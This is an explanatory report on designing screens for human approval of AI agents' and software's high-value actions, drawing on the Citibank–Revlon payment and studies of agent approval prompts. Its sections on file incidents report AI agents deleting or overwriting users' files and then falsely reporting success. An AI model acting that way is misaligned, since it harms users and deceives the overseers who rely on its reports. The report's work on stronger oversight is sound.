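# Interface design for human review of high-value automated actions

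## What a reviewer of an automated action has to decide

In human review of automated actions, software prepares an action, such as a payment, a trade or a purchase, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Banks and finance departments worked this way long before AI, with one employee entering a transfer and another releasing it. The software may now be an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps. The reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or escalates the action, and the pending action is the exact operation the system will carry out if the reviewer approves. Reviewers mostly see that operation through a screen, so the screen's design strongly affects which mistakes they catch.

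In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable agent matches suppliers' invoices with orders and prepares the payments. It proposes to pay a supplier $480,000. The company has paid this supplier 24 times, with a median payment of $41,000 and a maximum of $62,000. The supplier's bank account changed nine days ago. Company rules require two approvals for any payment above $250,000, and one is on file.

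### From proposal to execution

Software proposes an action, which a rule or a statistical model may select for review. The reviewer approves it, rejects it, or escalates it to someone with more authority or better information. The system then executes approved actions. Actions that were not selected for review execute without anyone having looked at them.

The company chooses how many actions to send for review. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out a range of arrangements. At one end, a person approves every action the agent takes. Further along, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the other end, a person only observes and may audit afterwards. IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments)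 or out of the ordinary, and wherever users have set their own limits. The $480,000 payment meets all four criteria. However, a fraudster who knows about a fixed limit, such as the $250,000 rule, can evade it by sending two invoices for $240,000, neither of which will need a second approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michael and Roesner compared five commercial AI agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and letting a language model decide.

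A reviewer's "reject" can mean several things. For the supplier payment, it might mean "wait for the second approval", "pay the old account instead", "the amount is wrong", or "this supplier does not exist". Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. They recommend that tools let people distinguish refusing a single action from refusing a whole approach. An agent that receives only a refusal may propose much the same payment again by another route. IMDA suggests a simple yes or no for routine requests, a chance to edit the plan for complex ones, and a written justification for high-risk ones.

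An approval can also cover more than the reviewer intends. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent described for IMDA's framework, permission to modify files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command holds permanently for that project or command. The reviewer of the $480,000 payment likewise needs to know whether approving it also means accepting the new bank account for every later invoice.

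Even when a reviewer understands what they are approving, the approval must still apply when the system carries out the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system ultimately exercises, and warns of time-of-check/time-of-use failures, in which conditions change between the check and the action. Suppose the reviewer approves "pay the supplier" and the payment system looks up the account number an hour later. Anyone who changes the account number in the supplier's record during that hour redirects the money, while the approval on file stays the same.

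### Two questions and two errors

The supplier payment has three anomalies. An anomaly is a feature of an action that departs from past practice, the records or the rules, whether or not the action is faulty. The amount is almost twelve times the median and nearly eight times the previous maximum, the account is new, and an approval is missing. Each could have an innocent cause. The supplier may have delivered a large machine after two years of spare parts and changed banks, and the second approver may have been on holiday. Somebody may also have typed an extra zero, since $48,000 would have been an ordinary payment. Or a thief may have written to the company in the supplier's name with new bank details and a large invoice.

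The reviewer has to decide whether they have the authority to release this payment now, and whether the company actually wants to make it. They don't have the authority yet, because the rules require two approvals and there is only one. The number of approvals doesn't show whether the company wants to make the payment, so a second signature wouldn't settle that question. Salerno and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they argue that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A screen that covers only authority encourages the reviewer to treat complete paperwork as proof that the payment is sound.

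A reviewer can misjudge an action's soundness by approving a faulty action (wrongful approval, which some studies call unsafe approval) or by stopping a legitimate one (wrongful rejection). The detection rate is the share of faulty actions that reviewers stop, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of legitimate actions they stop. Neither rate depends directly on the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed actions that are faulty, but the base rate affects how many errors of each kind a company ends up with.

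A reviewer can cut wrongful approvals to zero by rejecting everything, so a fair measure of a review screen has to measure how well reviewers tell good requests from bad ones separately from how readily they reject requests. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, does this with two quantities, sensitivity and the decision threshold. In this model, every request raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion has an average of 0 for legitimate requests and a higher average for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer rejects a request.

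Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates are enough to work backwards from:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The threshold is −z(wrongful rejection rate).

Suppose the company's reviewers handle 1,000 requests, of which 20 are faulty, a base rate of 2%. With the plain screen, they stop 60% of the faulty requests and 10% of the legitimate ones. The company then tries one screen that urges care with a red banner on every request, and another that has no banner but presents better evidence about each payment. All the figures are invented.

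| Screen | Detection rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 10% | 8 | 98 | 1.5 |
| Red banner | 80% | 24% | 4 | 235 | 1.5 |
| Better evidence | 80% | 10% | 4 | 98 | 2.1 |

The banner halves wrongful approvals by making reviewers more willing to refuse any payment. Their threshold for refusal drops from 1.28 to 0.71, so they also refuse 137 more legitimate payments, and they distinguish faulty payments from legitimate ones no better than before. With better evidence, reviewers catch the same 16 faulty payments without refusing any more legitimate ones. If an experiment reports only wrongful approvals, its readers cannot tell which of these two improvements occurred.

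A lower threshold for stopping a payment is sometimes justified. Suppose stopping a legitimate payment costs the company $1,000 in delay and phone calls, while releasing a faulty one loses the full amount. Stopping a $480,000 payment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1,000 ÷ 481,000, or about 0.2%. For a $500 payment, the chance must exceed 67%. Companies therefore have good reason to make reviewers stricter about large payments, as long as they don't mistake strictness for better judgement.

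The base rate also makes a reviewer's rejection rate hard to interpret. IMDA advises companies to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But if 2% of requests are faulty, a flawless reviewer would reject only 20 in 1,000, and a careless reviewer who rejected 20 at random would have the same rate. The rate is of little use until the company finds out which requests were faulty.

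### What a second reviewer adds

The rule that holds up the supplier payment is a form of maker-checker review, or the four-eyes principle, in which one person prepares or first approves an action and another must confirm it before it takes effect. When an AI agent prepares the payment, the agent is the maker and the human reviewer is the checker. The company in the example requires a further human check for payments above $250,000.

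If two reviewers use the plain screen and judge independently, and either can stop a payment, a faulty payment gets through only when both miss it. This happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the detection rate rises from 60% to 84%. Wrongful rejections also rise, from 10% to 19%, because both reviewers must approve a legitimate payment. Even so, d′ increases from 1.5 to about 1.9. The pair catches more faulty payments and rejects fewer legitimate ones than the reviewers with the red banner do. If the second reviewer just follows the first, the detection rate stays at 60%.

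Some of the clearest evidence on how independently reviewers work comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a drug dose before the first gives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses did the required double check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, attributes the lack of independence partly to a shortage of staff and time, and partly to familiarity. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A payments clerk could reason the same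 way about a supplier's twenty-fifth invoice.

Sharing a task can also reduce each person's effort, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who shared the job and expected no feedback on their own performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Even their combined results were no better than those of people working alone. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and their combined results were better than a single person's. A company can apply this remedy fairly cheaply by scoring each approver separately, including the one who signs second.

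Working with a machine may have a similar effect. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which people who inspected products alongside a robot looked for defects less attentively than people who worked alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The experiment lasted a single session, which may not resemble months of working with the same software. Still, the result is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. Experiments have examined this bias in many settings. When an agent has already matched an invoice to an order, the reviewer has a ready reason not to repeat the check.

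An independent check therefore requires more than a second reviewer. The nursing review recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order and look at the first nurse's verification only after finishing. For the $480,000 payment, the second approver would start from the purchase order and the supplier's earlier bank details, without seeing the agent's summary or the first approver's decision. People who read the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake, as the three who approved Citibank's accidental payment to Revlon's lenders did in 2020.

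### What the rules require

The best-known legal duty of human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covers only AI systems classed as high-risk under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and halt the system. The article requires separate verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety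 law. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers appears to fall outside the duty, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Annex III list as exhaustive and supplier payments are not on it. The nearest entry covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, and it exempts the detection of financial fraud. Adding a human approver does not change a system's class. Singapore's framework covers AI agents in general, but it is guidance, not law. In it, IMDA asks companies to keep approval requests short and clear about the risk, to train reviewers and audit their performance, and to deny an action by default when no reviewer is available.

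## Showing what the pending action will do

A short, clear approval request can still omit the fact the reviewer most needs. On 11 August 2020, three people handling a loan for Citibank approved what they believed was a $7.8 million payment, and the bank sent about $902 million. Citibank sued recipients who kept the money, and the trial judge, Jesse Furman, described the approval step by step in his February 2021 ruling.

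### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day it intended to pass on $7.8 million of interest. The remaining principal of $894 million was not due until 2023.

In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to redirect the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The person who entered the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL, so Flexcube sent the principal to the lenders by default.

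Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, reproduces the screen. The PRINCIPAL line shows an internal account and an instruction to overwrite the default. The person who entered the payment, the colleague who checked it, and the senior manager who gave the final approval all assumed that this field alone decided where the principal went, so the entry would have looked correct to them. The manager's email included the words "Principal is going to wash", meaning the internal account.

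In the final step, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. Staff expected some money to leave because the lenders were due interest. The same warning would have appeared if staff had filled in all three fields, so it couldn't help a reviewer tell a correct payment from a faulty one.

Later screenshots showed both the principal and the interest as paid, which didn't alarm staff either. They had entered the transaction as a full repayment, so they expected Flexcube to mark the principal as paid even if the money had gone to the internal account. The word "paid" described the loan's status in the software and didn't show where the money was. Staff found the error the next day during routine reconciliation, the comparison of a bank's records with the money that has actually moved. Reconciliation could expose the mistake because the bank's balances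 differed by $894 million from what the intended payment would have left.

By then the lenders had the money. Some returned it, but ten asset managers did not, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer*. They argued that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed and that they had no reason to expect such a mistake from a sophisticated bank. Furman ruled that they could keep the money. The Second Circuit reversed that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

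The lenders' argument also matters for screen design. Because the amount matched a real debt, checking the payment against the loan balance would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in where the money would go and when, not in a mistyped figure like the one a Citigroup trader entered in 2022.

### What the screen has to state

An effect statement shows the reviewer what the action will change. The Citibank case suggests most of what a payment's effect statement should contain.

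The total leaving the organisation comes first, because it would have conflicted most plainly with what the three people believed. The recipient matters because the money was supposed to go to an internal account. The source of funds would have been another clue, because Revlon had supplied only the interest and Citibank was about to repay its client's debt with its own money. The timing would have shown that the principal was being repaid three years early. The screen should also state whether the organisation can reverse the payment. Citibank could not simply recall its transfers, and recovering the withheld money took a lawsuit and an appeal.

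Finally, the reviewer needs to know about any default that will take effect. The bank sent out $894 million because two fields were left blank. Reviewers tend to look at what someone has filled in, and a blank field gives them little to check.

An amount means little without its currency. An invoice for 480,000 could be in dollars or yen, and the dollar payment would be worth more than a hundred times as much.

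The central part of Citibank's warning was:

> "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank"

It then asked whether to continue. A version that stated the effect might have looked like this:

> **US$901.8 million will leave Citibank today.**
>
> All of it will go to lenders on the Revlon loan: $7.8 million of interest from Revlon's money, and $894 million of principal from Citibank's own money. The principal is not due until 2023.
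>
> Nothing will go to the internal account. FRONT and FUND are not set to it, so the principal will follow the default route to the lenders.
>
> Citibank cannot recall these payments after release.
>
> [Send $901.8 million] [Stop and correct]

If staff had filled in all three fields, the first line would have shown $7.8 million. The amounts in the two versions differ by a factor of more than 100, so a reviewer could notice the difference without remembering what the manual required. This wording would have put the relevant figure in front of the reviewer, but nobody has tested it on bank staff, and people who are confident about a payment may skim even a good screen.

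The statement takes time to read. Seven facts about every $200 invoice would soon become a nuisance, so IMDA's advice to keep requests short is sensible. A company can put the total and the recipient first, and mention a default only when it changes where money goes or what the reviewer is agreeing to. It can also choose safer defaults. If Flexcube had kept principal inside the bank unless someone deliberately released it, the $894 million would have stayed there despite the same two omissions.

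For the supplier payment, the screen would show that $480,000 will move today from the company's operating account to the supplier's new bank account, and whether the bank can recall the payment. It would also show whether approval makes the new account the default for later invoices, because that could eventually cost the company more than this payment.

### Commands that hide their effects

Like Citibank's screen, many AI agents' approval requests show an instruction and leave the reviewer to work out its result. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems that pause for a person's approval and finds that most ask about single commands or calls to other software.

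*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports about AI agents misusing users' files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most were issues posted on the software site GitHub, and the others came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack a system, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

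Across the incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest of the cases involved leaked secrets such as passwords. Among cases where it was clear from the reports whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

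Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The categories can overlap.

Some of those commands were too complicated to read quickly. For example, when a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file, Codex sought approval for a compound command that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. One line could have described the effect, which was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one named file. Other commands were short but no more informative. Approving a request to run a program called setup.py permits whatever code the file contains, even though the request looks routine.

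The 31 cases show that this failure occurs in ordinary use, but not how often. People are more likely to post about a lost home directory than about a command that worked, and nobody knows how many approvals went well. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, starting from 100 reports the researchers had analysed by hand, and the researchers reviewed its output.

Reviewers can't always tell what a command will do by reading it, however carefully. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history, because a separate file in the project defines what "clean" means. The command is the same in both projects, so a reviewer who sees only the command has no basis for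 approving one and rejecting the other.

Wu and colleagues tested how much seeing a command's effects helps an approver, using a language model in place of a person. They built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approver saw the full conversation between user and agent, sometimes with a model's prediction of the command's effects and sometimes with a report of its actual effects from a trial run in an isolated copy of the project.

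| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe tasks with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predictions, the approver prevented more harm but still blocked most of the 102 safe commands, whereas with observed effects it blocked only one. Predicted effects allowed slightly less harm than observed ones, so a company that cared only about preventing damage might choose predictions, but its legitimate work would be constantly interrupted.

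The approver with observed effects blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, for a d′ of about 3.3, though that figure depends on a single wrongful rejection. TS-Guard, an existing safety model that judges the proposed command and the conversation, blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of their safe counterparts, for a d′ of zero. People may use reports of observed effects less consistently than a language model does, and the experiment can't show how well they would do. But people who saw only the command would also lack information about its effects.

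### Working out the effect before it happens

When an action affects files, the computer can try it before asking for approval. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access, and reports what changed. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state. The reports had a median length of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of the computer's activity. They listed mainly lasting file changes, attempts to connect to the network, visible output and reads of protected data.

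Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes back until the user reviews them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In eight, the agent saw the list of changed files, recognised the damage and undid it. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source folder to its destination and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment behaviour. YoloFS still held the changes for a person to reject, but the test included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have caught the deletion.

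Some actions can't be undone after a trial run. Restoring the files won't recover a password that a program has already sent to a stranger, so YoloFS requires permission before an agent reads sensitive files. Similarly, a bank can't send $480,000 to another bank as a trial and then withdraw it if the reviewer rejects the result.

The software can, however, calculate the result without sending anything. To execute a payment, it has to work out which accounts to debit and credit, and by how much, and it can show the reviewer those entries before release. In the Citibank case, this would have let staff make the comparison on the afternoon of the payment instead of the next day. The calculation must include defaults and current account records as well as the fields someone filled in, because the instruction alone doesn't determine where the money goes.

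### Why the requester's description is not enough

The person or agent requesting approval might describe the action's effect honestly and still be wrong, although relying on their description would be easier. Citibank's manager wrongly believed that the principal was going to the internal account and said so in writing. A screen that displayed his statement would have reassured anyone who read it.

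AI agents' accounts of their own actions are also unreliable. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that recorded the agent's reaction to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing were wrong and 11% gave a false account of what had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. An agent working from a forged invoice may likewise describe the payment as the forger intended. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which is mainly about an experiment on consequence statements, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) argue that the screen should display the action from a trusted record instead of the agent's paraphrase.

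The requester's description remains useful as a statement of intent, which software can compare with the calculated effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a system called EffectMatch that does this for changes to databases. Before execution, the user or the company's own application specifies the complete set of permitted changes, A. The system then carries out the operation provisionally and records the complete set of actual changes, E. There are three possible results:

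- If the record is complete and E = A, the operation can go ahead.
- If the record is complete and E ≠ A, the system cancels the operation.
- If the system can't establish that the record is complete, it treats the outcome as unknown and does not report success.

In their main example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also contains a trigger, a rule that makes further changes automatically, and the trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, but E contains an extra change, so EffectMatch reverses both changes. Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent must not supply A or E, because it would then be vouching for itself.

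Citibank intended to send $7.8 million to the lenders and $894 million to an internal account, but the payment as entered would send $901.8 million to the lenders. Software could have compared the two and found the mismatch without relying on anyone to notice it. This works only if someone states the intention separately, because software that derived it from the same faulty entry would have found no mismatch.

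Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 business tasks for which they had worked out the approved result in advance. They ran 39 combinations of task and introduced fault three times each, and EffectMatch rejected every faulty result and allowed every correct one. This is encouraging for routine operations with clear rules, but people had to write those rules, and there may be none for an unusual transaction like Revlon's.

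EffectMatch can compare only the type of change, the database table and the number of changes, or it can also compare the values. The simpler comparison catches an unexpected notification but would miss a payment of $480,000 where the company had approved $48,000, because both payments make one change of the same type to the same table.

### When an approval should lapse

An instruction can change after the reviewer has seen a correct statement of its effect. An approval that covers only "pay the supplier" still appears valid if someone changes the account number before the payment goes out. If the approval specifies the account and amount, the payment system can check them against the payment it is about to make and return it to the reviewer if they differ.

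European payment rules already require something similar, called dynamic linking, when a customer authorises an online payment. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the technical standards, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authorisation code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the specified payees. On that wording, swapping the amounts due to two payees would not invalidate the code, so a company that approves payments in batches should also lock the amount for each payee.

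The rule also requires providers to protect the information shown to the payer. In 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after authorised people approved a transfer that differed from the one shown on their screens. Linking an approval to the executed instruction helps only if the reviewer saw that same instruction.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by AI agents, uses signed digital records that reveal later tampering. An earlier version included a "Cart Mandate", which recorded the user's final authorisation for the exact items in a cart. The newer version has an open stage, which records the user's goals and limits before a cart is final. A person who approves "printer ink for under $100" at that stage has agreed to a range of possible purchases, and the exact effect becomes clear only once the agent has settled on a seller,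 a product and a price.

An unchanged instruction can also become wrong when circumstances change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that blocks a supplier after someone has approved its invoice. The amount and account are the same, but the approval should no longer count. EffectMatch therefore ties approval to the current state of the task as well as to the operation, and allows the system to use it only once. The approval stays used even if the system then crashes, because a system that sent a payment but never received the confirmation might otherwise try again and pay the supplier twice.

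None of this would have stopped Citibank's payment, because the bank executed the instruction its staff had approved. Linking protects against changes made after approval but not against a misunderstanding at the time of approval, so the company also needs the effect statement.

A company must also decide which changes should cancel an approval. If correcting a spelling in the payment reference sends the request back, reviewers will see the same payment repeatedly and may stop reading it. A new amount, currency, recipient account, source of funds or payment date should require fresh approval. A change in whether the company can reverse the payment should too. The same applies to a change in any default that affects these facts, even if nobody has edited the payment itself.

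## Comparing the action with past ones

The screen has to show a pending action next to earlier ones so that the reviewer can judge it. An accurate message such as "$480,000 will move today" is alarming only to someone who remembers that this supplier usually gets about $41,000, and a person who approves payments to several hundred suppliers won't remember that.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, describes how it happened. In mid-March, screening for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, and the technology team told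 a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

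The detail about the zeros comes from people familiar with the incident. According to *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), Citi confirmed a manual error but not the amount. The zeros don't fully explain the figure, since 280 followed by 15 zeros would be $280 quadrillion.

A plausibility limit, a ceiling above which a field refuses any amount, would have stopped the entry before a second person had to check it. Even a limit equal to the bank's market value, which Lake (2025) puts at about $150 billion in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, would have blocked an entry 540 times as large. Citi told Lake that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have kept the money in the bank. Citi seems to have had some such limit on outgoing payments, but the figure could still enter its internal ledgers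 through the backup screen.

A limit high enough for a global bank will miss smaller errors. In the same month, an employee in Citi's wealth business pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount, and the bank almost moved about $6 billion to a customer, more than a thousand times the intended sum (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). The payment would have passed a $150 billion limit, but it would probably have looked far too large beside the customer's earlier transfers. Citi has since set up a companywide tool to vet large, anomalous payments, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*.

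In the $280 case, Citi didn't need a history for comparison. The four original payments were still stuck in its system, and the backup screen could have shown their total beside the new entry.

### Choosing what to compare

To build a comparison, a designer chooses a group of past actions and a property to measure, calculates how much the pending action differs from the group, and decides how to display the result.

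The choice of reference group determines what counts as normal. For the supplier payment, the obvious group is the 24 earlier payments to the same supplier. The company could also use all payments for the same type of purchase, or payments from the same month in earlier years. The same-month group makes more sense for an insurance premium due every January.

*SR-Fraud* (2026) reports a test of how the wrong history affects an AI agent that screens payments for fraud. The agent judged the same 5,650 transactions, 3.9% of them fraudulent, under three conditions. It blocked 4.5% of them with the correct history, 60.6% with someone else's history, picked at random, and 1.9% with no history. The share of fraud it caught was 29 percentage points higher with the wrong history than with the correct one, but only because it also blocked most of the legitimate transactions. A human reviewer might notice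 the mismatch, provided the screen showed whose history it was.

Comparing an action with two reasonable groups of past actions can also give conflicting results. *PersonaAgent* (2026), which covers another fraud-detection system, describes a transaction that scored at the 99th percentile on a summary of spending, although its amount was below the merchant's usual level. Another transaction scored at the 7th percentile on the same summary, although its amount was far above the merchant's usual level. A screen that showed only one of these comparisons would have hidden the conflict.

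A payment of ordinary size can be unusual in other ways. It may be for the third invoice in a month from a supplier who normally sends one, arrive at two in the morning, or go to a recipient the company has never paid. In a check for duplicates, the warning sign is instead a close match with an earlier payment, such as the same supplier and amount with an invoice number that differs only by a hyphen.

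*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a paper about a model of payment behaviour, describes a cluster of payment histories dominated by attempts to get past fraud controls. The median gap between a response, such as a rejection, and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes in that cluster and 22.8 hours outside it. One person changed the card after a first rejection, changed both card and device after a second, and succeeded 120 seconds after the first attempt. An AI agent that keeps resubmitting a rejected payment with small changes would produce a similar history, so the interface should show reviewers earlier rejected requests as well as completed payments.

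### Calculating the departure

The z-score, a common measure of how unusual a number is, subtracts the group's average from the number and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It works badly when the group contains a few extreme values, because they inflate the standard deviation and so lower their own z-scores. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, illustrate this with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 plus 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers have z-scores of only about 1.9, well below the usual cutoff of 3. No value in a group of ten can score above 2.85, however extreme it is.

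A company can avoid that ceiling by leaving the pending payment out of the group, but old errors in the history would still inflate the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a robust z-score, which replaces the average with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median. Nearly half the values can be wildly wrong without making the median or the MAD arbitrarily large. The two large values among the ten numbers each get a robust score of about 26. Oracle's software documentation page *Modified Z-Score* recommends the same method for small data sets.

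Payment amounts usually need one more adjustment. Most payments are modest and a few are large, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that data with this kind of skew can produce false outliers if one assumes a normal distribution. Taking logarithms largely fixes this, and it also means that a payment of twice the usual amount departs from the norm exactly as far as a payment of half. The score is then:

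robust z = (log₁₀ of pending amount − median of log₁₀ past amounts) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal curve. Suppose the supplier's 24 payments have a MAD of 0.08 in log₁₀ units. Since 10 to the power 0.08 is about 1.2, half the payments were within a factor of 1.2 of the median, or between about $34,000 and $49,000. For the pending payment:

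robust z = (5.681 − 4.613) ÷ (1.4826 × 0.08) ≈ 9.0

Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating any value with a modified z-score above 3.5, which for this supplier means any payment above about $107,000. The largest previous payment, $62,000, has a score of only 1.5.

### The same score for a legitimate payment

Now suppose the supplier has maintained the company's machines for two years at around $40,000 a month, and the two have agreed that the company will pay for the third year in advance, for a total of $480,000. This payment is legitimate, but it also scores 9.0 because the formula uses only the amount and the history.

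A different reference group would give a very different score. If the company's annual contracts with all its suppliers have a median of $450,000 and a MAD of 0.10, the same payment scores 0.2. Both scores are correct, but the reviewer has to work out which comparison applies and can't do that from "9.0" or "0.2" alone. The screen therefore has to name the group and show the nearest precedents, with the reason for each. Here, those would be the largest earlier payments to this supplier and payments of about $480,000 to others.

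The requester shouldn't be able to choose which group of past payments the new one is compared with. Otherwise, a thief could lower the score from 9.0 to 0.2 by writing "annual renewal" on a forged invoice. The software should compare the payment with annual contracts only if the company's own records contain such a contract, and even then it should keep the supplier's history on the screen.

### Scores, ratios, percentiles and charts

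The same departure can look quite different depending on the format. These are three possible payments to the supplier, with the history unchanged:

| Pending payment | Robust z-score | Compared with largest earlier payment | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $63,000 | 1.6 | 1.02 times | Above all 24 |
| $480,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 times | Above all 24 |
| $4,800,000 | 17.4 | 77 times | Above all 24 |

The percentile is the weakest of the three here, since it can't separate a payment slightly above the old maximum from one 77 times as large. Reviewers need no statistical training to understand "nearly eight times the largest earlier payment", but the ratio doesn't account for how much the supplier's payments normally vary. The score does. If the earlier payments had been erratic, with the same median and a MAD of 0.35, the $480,000 payment would score only 2.1. This makes the score useful for deciding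 which payments to send for review, though few reviewers will know what a score of 9 means.

Experiments on reading numbers offer some guidance, although none involved approving payments. In a study described by Iglewicz and Hoaglin, Collett and Lewis (1976, *The Subjective Nature of Outlier Rejection Procedures*) showed students nine random numbers and one planted outlier, which was always the largest. Students found the outlier much more often when the numbers were in order. They were also more likely to call the largest number an outlier when the other nine were more spread out, apparently because they looked at the gap between the top two numbers and ignored the overall spread. A ratio to the largest earlier payment also compares only two numbers, which makes it easy to grasp but may encourage the same mistake. Collett and Lewis also found that the same person could judge differently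 on different occasions, which is a good reason to have software consistently calculate how far a payment differs from past ones.

Graphs help with some tasks. In *The Effects Of Experience And Data Presentation Format On An Auditing Judgment*, Anderson and Mueller (2005) gave 82 senior auditors and 130 accounting students 27 periods of a company's sales and five related measures, as either graphs or tables. Participants judged how closely each measure tracked sales, then predicted current sales. The statistically expected answer was $900 million, which participants missed by an average of $16 million with graphs and $56 million with tables. This is fairly encouraging, because forming an expectation is part of a payment reviewer's job. But earlier studies had mixed results. One that used only seven periods of sales found no difference between formats, and a supplier's history is often about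 that short.

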